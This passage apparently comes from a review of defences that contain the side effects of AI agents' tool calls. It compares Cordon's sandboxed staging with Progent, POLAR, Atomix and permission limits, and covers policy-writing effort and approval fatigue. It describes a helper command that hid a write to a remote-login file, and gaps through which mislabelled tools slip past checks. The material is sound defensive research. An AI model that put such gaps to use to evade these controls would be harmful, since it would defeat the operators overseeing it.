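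*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) relies more on what the code does. Cordon runs commands on a copy of the user's files, with the network blocked by default. If a tool declares that it needs the network, Cordon lets it reach only listed hosts. Afterward, Cordon compares the copy with the original files and checks every change, together with any outgoing messages, before any of them take effect. In one test, a routine-looking helper command added data to a file that controls remote logins. Nothing in the request revealed this, but the change appeared in the copy, and Cordon blocked it.

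Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 risky workflows, while adapters modelled on existing defences did so in 14. Chen and colleagues designed these workflows around the risks that Cordon addresses, so it would probably stop a smaller share of other attacks. When the user approved every request, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, with one approval per workflow. On samples from two benchmarks of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

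Cordon observes changes only on systems it controls. It can hold back a call to a tool on someone else's computer, but once it releases the call, it can't see or undo what the remote code does. Chen and colleagues exclude tools with unobservable effects from Cordon's guarantees. Trofimov and Novikov note that Atomix and Cordon both depend on declarations kept by the system that runs the agent, such as whether a call is safe to repeat.

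| System | Basis of its rules | If the label hides a write |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Names, descriptions and arguments | Allows the call, and the write happens |
| Doshi and colleagues' proposal | Labels from the server | Allows the call, and the write happens |
| POLAR | Handwritten undo relations | Blocks the call only if the author knew of the write |
| Atomix | Effect class in an adapter | Handles the write correctly only if the adapter's author knew of it |
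| Cordon | Observed file changes, declared outside effects | Catches changes to local files |
| Database role, file and network limits | The operation the code attempts | Refuses the write if it exceeds the permissions |

Even in the last row, the label still has some influence, because an administrator may use it to decide which permissions to grant. But if the label omits a write, the tool now fails when it tries to write instead of making a hidden change, which gives its author a reason to correct the label. Tool authors also gain a reason to request more access than they need, since extra access prevents failures caused by missing permissions.

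### Objections and costs

POLAR's results in the shop show how much usefulness can be lost when a restriction fits the job badly. Limits that match the job can preserve most of it. In Huang and colleagues' sandbox, for example, `git_add` still worked on an ordinary file. Staging causes some loss that better rules can't remove, because some tasks depend on a response. As Trofimov and Novikov point out, an agent that negotiates for a user has to send an offer before it can learn the other side's reaction.

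**The work of writing policies.** An Atomix adapter takes about 17 lines of code, and Kovalenko and Redchych say the declarations in EffectWorld take little effort to write. But they wrote the tools themselves, so they knew what each one did. With somebody else's tool, most of the work is finding out what it does, and careful people can disagree about the answer. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 MCP tools by how far their effects can be undone. When one of them reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings an AI had proposed, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the originals.

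Models can write the policies, as in Progent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that this adds a weakness, because policy updates depend on prompting a model, and recommends that a separate model evaluate them. Progent's solver prevents the model from widening a policy unnoticed, but it can't detect whether the first policy was too wide. An operator with little time could start with restrictions that don't require studying individual tools, such as Cordon's default of no network access.

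A tool can have broader permissions than its task requires. An MCP server often uses one database account for all its tools. If one tool reports on orders and another cancels them, the account needs write permission, so the report tool has it too. The operator can run the two tools as separate servers with separate accounts, but this doesn't help if an outside service offers only one credential that can do everything. Asking the user about each sensitive call is more precise but tiring. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs through their own guard, and it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run.

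Waghmare and Sufi call a change fully reversible only if someone recorded the earlier state, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A sent message fails the last condition even if the sender deletes it. When the researchers restored a saved copy of a file that a colleague had since edited, they erased the colleague's work along with the agent's change.

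The only protection against such effects is to stop them before they happen, and staging holds them back only until the system releases them. Releasing several at once adds the risk that only some will succeed, which no system above the tools can rule out. If Atomix releases two emails and the second fails permanently, Atomix can only record that the first was sent.
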